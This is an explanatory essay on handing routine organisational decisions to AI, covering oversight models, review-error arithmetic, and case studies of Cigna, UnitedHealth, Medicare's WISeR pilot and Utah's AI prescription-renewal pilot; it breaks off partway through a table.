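# Handing fast organisational decisions to AI: speed and consistency against human oversight

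## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Shops, insurers, hospitals, courts and employers make many routine decisions, such as whether to refund a purchase, pay a claim, renew a prescription or interview an applicant. For most of the twentieth century, a trained employee made each one, sometimes using a formula or checklist. Organisations now pass a growing share of these decisions to AI systems, chiefly because software answers in seconds and is expected to treat similar cases alike. Delegation means letting an AI system make the decision, or adopting its recommendation in nearly every case. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person notice, stop or reverse the system's decisions, and every check uses some of the time that delegation saved.

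### Four arrangements

An online furniture shop might receive 1,000 refund requests a week. In one, a customer writes that a table arrived scratched, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. Without AI, the refunds manager reads the message, looks at the photograph, checks the shop's policy and decides. The shop can use an AI system in this work in four ways.

**The AI advises.** The manager opens the request and sees the note "probably valid, 80%" beside it. She still reads the file and makes the decision herself. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who can gather more information with some effort, and shows that even advice can make the final decision worse. The advice can shift the person's belief enough that they stop looking, even though it isn't accurate enough to replace what they would have found. For example, the manager might see "80%" and not enlarge the photograph.

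**The AI drafts and a person signs.** The system writes the decision and the reply, but nothing goes out until the manager approves it. This approval is called sign-off, and it becomes nominal review when it is too quick or too constrained to change the outcome.

**The AI decides and people audit.** The system sends the refund or refusal within seconds, and on Friday the manager reads a sample of the week's decisions and reverses the bad ones where she can. She can still pay customers the system wrongly refused, but she will rarely recover money it wrongly paid out. Many shops would add escalation, in which the system passes certain cases, such as those above £500, to a person to decide.

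**The AI decides alone.** Nobody at the shop looks at a decision unless a customer complains, so the shop relies on customers to find errors.

Writers on AI governance often classify oversight by the person's role in the decision process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision; a person on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions; and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Oversight from over the loop can handle large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux, whose taxonomy *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows, think "in" and "on" differ in kind. The process cannot produce an output without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop can only correct what it would produce anyway. For example, refunds that need the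 manager's sign-off stop when she falls ill, whereas refunds she only audits continue and their errors accumulate unnoticed.

### Formal and real authority

A manager who must sign off on a decision has formal authority over it but may not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each spend effort finding out which project is best. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves what the informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests roughly agree, because an informed proposal is better than a guess. The subordinate therefore holds real authority whenever the boss is uninformed, even though the boss keeps formal authority.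 Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency are among the conditions that give the subordinate more real authority.

When an AI system takes the subordinate's place, it has processed the message, the photograph and the purchase history before the manager opens the file. If she receives 240 drafts in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means redoing the work and perhaps writing down a reason. Real authority gradually shifts to the system, although her job description still gives her formal authority and she still takes the blame.

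Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also considers the vendor, which the 1997 model leaves out. A firm that buys a commercial AI model can rewrite its instructions but cannot undo the training the vendor used to tune it towards values such as safety and honesty. Park compared versions of one openly available model from before and after such training, and found the tuned version much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. The test scenarios were serious management dilemmas, so the finding may matter little for scratched tables. It matters more where a decision trades one group's interests against another's, because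 the vendor has already settled part of the firm's policy.

Managers may accept an AI system's decisions without checking them even if they are not lazy or credulous. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence, encourages this, but a perfectly rational employee can do it too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result. The worker bears the effort of checking, while the institution bears much of the loss from an error, so delegating without checking can be the worker's best choice and a bad one for the employer. In the model, a very small difference in how well two people detect errors can lead one to check carefully and the other not to check at all.

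A firm that wants to know who decides might start by counting overrides, the cases in which a person replaces the system's decision with their own. But a manager who has overridden none of 5,000 draft decisions may have an excellent system or may not be reading the drafts. The firm could tell which by planting a few wrong drafts among the real ones and checking whether the manager catches them.

### Bias, noise and correlated error

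Whether this shift in real authority matters depends on the mistakes each decision-maker makes. Bias is error that leans one way on average, as when the shop refuses too many valid requests. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts, as when two clerks look at the same scratch and only one pays. Correlated error is the same mistake repeated in every similar case because one system decides them all.

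Noise is easy to underrate because nobody normally sees two employees decide the same case. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that had its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, independently price the same realistic case files. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, the gap between quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, so a customer's price depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file.

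A fixed formula has no noise of this sort, which partly explains why simple statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered some twenty studies that compared the two on matters such as success in training or relapse into crime. The rules matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues (2000) made the same comparison across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

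That record supports delegation less firmly than it may seem to. The studies covered outcomes that somebody could later score, and people had chosen what the rules should measure. Meehl also saw that a rule misses the rare decisive fact outside its formula. It might predict that a man who goes to the cinema every week will go this week, even though he has just broken his leg. The record also concerns simple rules, and a large language model, the kind of AI system that now drafts many decisions, is not one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) starts from the observation that small changes in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. A shop that buys such a system to get rid of noise should send it the same request several times in different words before assuming that the noise is gone.

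Getting rid of noise makes the remaining errors correlated. Suppose the AI misreads the policy's special clause for made-to-order furniture and wrongly refuses all 20 such requests each week. Among ten clerks, one might have made that mistake. But a repeated mistake is easier to repair than a scattered one. A random audit of 100 decisions has roughly an 87% chance of including at least one of these refusals, and one is enough to expose the misreading if the auditor thinks to ask whether the system treats every made-to-order item this way.

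Average accuracy can hide such clusters. In Gans's model, an AI is reliable near the points it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them, and more requests fall in the longer gaps. Gans uses the example of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. For the same reason, a vendor's test that gives every type of request equal weight can show better results than the shop gets.

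### When review lowers errors

The natural remedy for any of these mistakes is to have a person look at each decision first. A reviewer removes errors by catching them, but she also adds errors by reversing decisions that were right. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. Per decision, review removes e·d errors and adds (1 − e)·w. It lowers the total only if

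e·d > (1 − e)·w

and it pays only if the difference, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. The formula treats all errors as equally bad. It also assumes that a caught error turns into a correct decision, which is reasonable for a yes-or-no refund and less so for an amount of money.

A manager's review can reduce errors only slightly, or even add to them. Suppose the AI gets 5% of 1,000 requests wrong, making 50 errors and 950 correct decisions. The manager wrongly reverses 2% of the correct ones, which adds 19 errors. If she catches half of the AI's errors, she removes 25, and the shop ends with 44, six fewer than before. If she catches a fifth, she removes only 10, and the shop ends with 59, nine more than without review. She breaks even at a catch rate of 38%. At three minutes a file, the review takes 50 hours, so even at the higher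 catch rate she spends more than eight hours for each net error removed. That could be worthwhile where an error injures a patient, but not where it concerns a scratched table.

Holding the reviewer fixed, at d = 50% and w = 2%, and changing only the AI gives the following picture per 1,000 decisions:

| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review | Catch rate needed to break even |
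|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 116 | 8% |
| 5% | 50 | 44 | 38% |
| 2% | 20 | 29.6 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | 24.8 | impossible |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre system's decisions can make a good system's decisions worse, even with the same skill. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out how awkward it is for organisations to adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to control its quality. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Some pairings may still do better, but organisations can't assume that adding a human reviewer will improve decisions.

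The reviewer's detection rate, d, also tends to fall as the AI's error rate, e, falls, because inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers checking consistently rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker one stayed alert.

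Less is known about w, which many models of checking leave out. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so follow AI advice least where it would help them most. If that is right, wrong reversals will be concentrated in the hard cases. Himmelreich proposes that decision-makers commit in advance to deferring to the AI. This goes further than the formula, under which a reviewer with a modest w is still worth having where e is high.

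Saving time is a separate reason to stop checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) leaves aside wrong reversals and considers only when looking for errors saves more time than it takes. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to fix and 600 to clear up if it escapes, checking stops saving time once the AI errs in fewer than about 0.85% of cases. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident a system is that good takes 352 audited drafts without a failure. Guessing the error rate instead is risky. In an experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

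The audit has to use the AI's drafts before anyone corrects them. Auditing the corrected work hides the AI's errors, a problem that *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. In one worked example, the AI is right 66.7% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final decisions are right. If a manager sees only the 90% figure and removes the reviewer, one decision in three will be wrong.

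Review is worth most when the AI is almost good enough to run unreviewed, and worth less when the AI is much better or worse than that. This follows from the formula once the comparison includes the shop's option of doing without the AI. Suppose staff working unaided get 8% of refunds wrong, and keep d at 50% and w at 2%. If the AI also errs 8% of the time, staff alone or the AI alone would make 80 errors per 1,000 refunds, while the AI with a reviewer would make about 58, so review prevents about 22 errors. If the AI errs 5% of the time, review prevents only six. If it errs 12.5% of the time, the AI with a reviewer makes 80 errors, the same number as staff working without the AI.

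Recent theory also produces the same hump-shaped pattern. Gans's results imply that a signal showing which answers to trust is most valuable where using the AI blindly would just break even, though Gans has in mind an indicator of reliability, not a human reviewer. In Azevedo's model, the amount of work an organisation should delegate under review peaks where the AI is right about 75% of the time. That figure depends on Azevedo's assumptions about how the cost of oversight grows, so the finding that there is a peak is more reliable than the 75% figure.

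The same reasoning applies to individual requests within a week, and it favours escalating some to a person over having a person sign off every one. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found value in automating some cases and leaving others to people, but negligible further value in also showing those people the AI's prediction. To sort its refunds this way, the shop needs a system that reports a confidence level for each decision. *The Checking Problem* (2026) observes that without one, reviewers have no basis for triage.

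## Health insurance coverage: Cigna, UnitedHealth and Medicare's WISeR pilot

A health insurer deciding whether to pay for a blood test or an operation has much the same task as the furniture shop deciding on a refund, but a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain or in debt. American insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. They can check this when the bill arrives, or before treatment through prior authorization, an approval the doctor must obtain for the insurer to pay. In many states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Refusing a claim properly therefore takes more time and money to process than approving it, unless software reduces the work.

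### Cigna: denials in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, built a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, in the early 2010s. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated it with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. By their account, the system works in four steps:

1. A clinic or laboratory sends Cigna a bill that identifies the procedure and the patient's diagnosis.
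2. Software looks for that pair on a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness.
3. If the pair is missing, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
4. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically without opening the patients' files, and each patient receives a letter with the doctor's signature.

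PxDx is a lookup table, far simpler than a language model. Unlike the statistical rules Meehl studied, it applies a coverage policy and makes no prediction that anyone could later check.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. The doctors kept formal authority over every denial, but nobody can exercise medical judgement at that speed. Their review was nominal, and the people who wrote the list had made the decisions in advance.

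For many small claims, the system replaced automatic payment, so it took little careful work away from doctors. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills than to question them. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after its staff considered the change in 2014. The company had been paying every claim for the test without review, and staff estimated that listing it would let Cigna refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change saved money only if doctors did not read the files.

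Patients bore the cost of any mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. The second doctor's letter referred to those records, so a slower human review had evidently repeated the mistake. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

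Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that PxDx doesn't prevent anyone from receiving care, because the review comes after treatment. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, objected that the company had been paying these claims before PxDx existed, and the 2014 plan supports him, at least for the nerve test. But the reporters could not establish how many claims the system approves, so it may also speed up payments as Cigna says. Alan Muney, who developed the system, defended the denials, arguing that the list let Cigna cheaply refuse claims it had a right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care.

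None of this establishes an error rate. A mistaken entry in the list would repeat the same error across claims, which an audit of even a few dozen denials for each procedure could expose. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members in California have sued, arguing that the system fails to meet the state's requirement for a thorough, fair and objective review. California has since required that only a clinician may deny coverage on grounds of medical necessity.

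### UnitedHealth: predicting the length of a nursing-home stay

The dispute at UnitedHealth Group concerns a prediction that people use before a doctor becomes involved. The company is the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage, the private branch of Medicare, which is the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they save money when members use less care. Some members leaving hospital need a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

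UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to help manage these stays. The tool matches each patient with similar people in a database of 6 million, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). From those earlier cases, it estimates how long the patient will stay and what care they will need.

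UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the company uses the prediction. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses it to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can deny coverage, and the company says that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for admission decisions in May 2023.

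The *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed by patients and their families in a lawsuit named after the patient Gene Lokken, alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override patients' own doctors while knowing that the tool had a "90% error rate". The health news outlet STAT had also obtained documents on how naviHealth managed its staff. According to Ars Technica's summary of them, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT described this as an overall target in its own summary for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, so case managers could presumably offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one.

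Both accounts could be true. A coordinator who can approve coverage but not deny it, and who risks dismissal for approving too many days, has a strong reason to refer the case to a medical director once the predicted date arrives. The physician then decides, as the company says, but the prediction has helped determine which cases they see and when. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the physician keeps formal authority, but their real authority depends on how independently they examine the case.

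In at least one case, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay, 16.6 days, in asserting that a patient named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. Payment was denied two days later, according to records obtained by STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman. Walter's insurer, which had hired naviHealth, was a different company, Security Health Plan, and one case cannot establish a general practice. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with a process in which physicians never rely on the tool.

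In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with their contract claims, since UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The main question left is who made those decisions, so the court will probably not decide whether patients needed more care.

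Even on that narrower question, a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth on 9 March 2026 to give the plaintiffs internal documents on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed this because the allegations concerned the insurer's contractual promises.

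In the most recent dispute, UnitedHealth asked on 10 August to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the request came too late because UnitedHealth had known since 2023 that their clients were claiming to have overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised human review. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. As of the August filings, the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify the case as a class action.

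### Why a 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

The "90% error rate" in the complaint covers only denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs allege that about nine in ten of these were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. PBS News Hour reported a similar share from federal data for 2021, when insurers issued more than 49 million denials. At those rates, 10,000 denials produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 18 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. The number could be as high as 9,998, because nobody re-examined the 9,980 denials that patients did not appeal.

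More appeals narrow the range less than one might expect. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the health department's internal watchdog, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 180 appeals, 171 reversals and nine refusals upheld. Very different error rates could produce exactly those numbers:

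| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86% | 1% |
| 500 | 34% | 2% |
| 900 | 19% | 9% |
| 950 | 18% | 18% |

The overturn rate equals the error rate only in the bottom row, where people appeal correct denials as often as wrong ones. That is unlikely, because a patient with a strong case and a determined doctor has more reason to appeal. If people appeal wrong denials more often, the overturn rate overstates the error rate. But it could also understate it, since the sickest patients, who may need care the most, may have the least energy to appeal.

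Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons other than error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an appeal the insurer rejects goes to an independent reviewer. A decision for the patient at that stage counts against the plan's public quality rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede them. Insurers also attribute some denials to missing paperwork, and a denial that was reasonable on an incomplete file can be reversed once the documents arrive. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials. A rate that high could result as easily from a policy of conceding appeals as from thousands of separate mistakes.

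Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general used such a sample in an earlier study, which the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) summarises. Expert reviewers examined 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and judged 13% of the first group and 18% of the second to be errors. The study traced the errors to both manual and computerised review. It covered many kinds of care, so 13% isn't the error rate for nursing homes or for nH Predict, but it is far below 90% and includes patients who never appealed.

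The 2026 figures are also weaker evidence about nH Predict than they seem. The inspector general found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing-facility admission, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves, and that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. But those requests were for admissions in June 2024, a year after UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions. NaviHealth also denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term hospitals, two settings where the company says it does not use nH Predict. If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, naviHealth's high denial rates must have another cause.

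A wrong denial harms patients even when they win on appeal. KFF notes that in the 2024 cases, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many members owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

### WISeR: paying vendors when Medicare does not pay

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, long made little use of prior authorization. That changed on 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It applies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds.

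The pilot addresses the real problem of wasteful spending. In its call for vendors, CMS cited an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of American health spending. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, opposes WISeR but also gives the case for it, which is that traditional Medicare pays for each service and so gives doctors a reason to order more. CMS says it chose services prone to fraud, waste or low-value use, and that refusing them can also protect patients from unnecessary procedures.

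In each of the six states, a doctor who wants assurance that Medicare will pay sends a request to a private company hired by CMS. The company uses AI to help assess the request and should answer within 72 hours. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMMI ushers in new era with WISeR model*, CMS rules let the company approve a request without human review but require a clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial. The doctor can resubmit a denied request, and a denial can be appealed to Medicare. The company receives a share of the spending its decisions avert, but it earns nothing on a denial that the patient overturns on appeal, and CMS reduces its payments if its quality scores are poor.

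Requiring a clinician only for denials makes sense if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval. But the clinician works for the vendor, which pays for the review time and loses income whenever the clinician catches a wrong denial. The vendor therefore has little reason to want the high catch rate that the review formula calls for.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group known as EFF, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. They include the following:

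- Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.
- Vendors missed the 72-hour target for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.
- About a month before the launch, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request until the software worked.
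- Low quality scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5–10%.

If Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, carried out its plan, a patient's chance of approval depended heavily on where they lived. An Ohio patient whose request got through would have been approved automatically, while Virtix, the vendor for Washington, was refusing most requests under the same federal programme. Six vendors with six systems can bring back the inconsistency that software is supposed to reduce. The Ohio plan did not guarantee quick answers either. In March, doctors there complained that patients in severe pain had waited weeks.

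A penalty of 5–10% may be too small to discourage unjustified denials. Suppose a vendor earns $100 for each denial that stands, so 1,000 justified denials bring in $100,000. If it adds 200 unjustified denials and patients get 34 of them overturned, the same share as in the nursing-facility data, it collects on 1,166 denials. Even after the maximum 10% cut, it earns $104,940. Successful resubmissions would shrink that gain, and CMS can also withhold payment or demand corrections, so the real incentive to deny is weaker than this arithmetic suggests, but it remains. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims recover the cost of their reviews and have no such stake in the outcome.

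In the first three months, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies pressing them for corrections, as Hanson (2026) describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about its pattern of denials. It threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, which had missed an extended deadline for its online portal. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed launch schedule and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.

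The delays held up patients' care, according to an April 2026 Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, published in Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Procedures that had taken about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight weeks. The University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average for an answer, even for urgent requests. Neither source is neutral, because Cantwell is a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot and the hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay. But CMS's letters describe similar backlogs in other states.

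CMS told members of Congress that vendors were reaching decisions within about one to three days. Both figures can be accurate if they measure different things. A vendor may decide quickly but take three weeks to send the letter, and the doctor cannot act until it arrives. The speed gained from delegation is therefore best measured from the doctor's request to the doctor's receipt of the answer.

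Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. The vendor refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March after his doctor appealed, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Bill Curry, who drove ten hours over two trips for an injection that used to require one trip. CMS may save money when patients give up, but they would be forgoing necessary care as well as wasteful care.

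Congress has so far left the pilot running. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR effectively moved some payment decisions to the vendors, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that an attempt to repeal the pilot failed in the Senate in July on a party-line vote. Current government funding expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents have another chance to add a ban to the next spending bill. CMS may also extend the pilot to more services. A 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, where a wait of several weeks could do far more harm.

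### The AI, the incentives or the rollout?

The rushed rollout is the best explanation for WISeR's delays. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and a vendor. Missing letters and a portal that does not open are ordinary failures of a new computer system and could have happened without AI. They should become less common as vendors finish their software. If waits in Washington are still several weeks long in 2027, the rushed rollout will no longer be enough to explain them.

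Virtix earns money by refusing requests, which could explain its high denial rate. But the rate could also be high because doctors in Washington had been ordering many unnecessary procedures, the problem CMS set out to fix. Innovaccer planned to approve everything, against its financial interest, so payment doesn't determine every decision a vendor makes. Still, Cigna and UnitedHealth strengthen the argument that financial incentives lead to denials. Cigna's doctors issued hundreds of thousands of denials from a lookup table, and naviHealth refused most requests for rehabilitation hospitals without nH Predict, by the company's account. Both insurers saved money when a refusal stood, and neither needed sophisticated AI to refuse requests in large numbers.

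There is little direct evidence against the AI itself, partly because the public knows so little about the vendors' systems. Cheap automation can do harm even when it is accurate, because it lets insurers profit from refusals that would once have cost more than they saved, as with Cigna's nerve test. CMS could check the accuracy of WISeR's systems with the method the inspector general used in 2022. Independent clinicians would review a random sample of the requests each vendor handled, without knowing what the vendor decided. The sample would have to include approvals, since a vendor that approves useless procedures is also failing. Giving some of the same requests to contractors who earn nothing from a denial would help to distinguish denials caused by the payment terms from those caused by genuine overuse.

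## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

The main worry about automating prescription renewals is that a wrong approval may leave a patient taking a drug that has become unsafe, whereas with insurance claims it is a wrong refusal. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, a company whose AI system interviews the patient and judges whether the medicine should continue. At first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Under the pilot's plan, doctors will later review renewals only after they have been sent to the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample of them.

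### What the state agreed not to enforce

In the United States, renewing a prescription normally takes a licensed prescriber, so renewals by Doctronic's AI would ordinarily be illegal. Utah allowed them through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract in which officials promise not to enforce particular rules against a company while it tests a product. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run such tests. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and either side can end it at any time.

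The agreement lets the AI authorise renewals without a licence. It also protects Doctronic's doctors from state discipline merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. Once advance review ends, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never seen it. Cigna's medical directors also signed decisions they had not examined, but Utah has accepted the practice in writing.

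Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

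The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The Office's memorandum also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

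### One request, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Her request goes through five steps, according to the agreement and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026):

1. She confirms that she is in Utah, chooses a pharmacy in the state, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, the dose and the name, and compares the name with her ID. If it can't match them, it ends the request and gives her an email address for technical support.
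3. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes her to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. It asks whether the drug is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether she has any allergies or new illnesses. It also asks whether she has had the laboratory tests she was due.
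5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

The system should escalate when the patient's answers conflict, when her condition is complicated or falls outside the guidelines, or when she may be having complications from the drug. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. The pharmacist's check remains after doctors become less involved, but it depends on the pharmacist noticing a problem.

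Much depends on the interview in the fourth step. Surescripts can show that she collected lisinopril in March, but the system will have no record of an April blood test that found failing kidneys unless she mentions it.

### How the doctors step back

The agreement reduces review in three phases as the number of patients grows. Even if doctors find no serious failures in a phase, the true failure rate could be above zero. The last column gives the highest rate consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence.

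| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Failure rate a clean record could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
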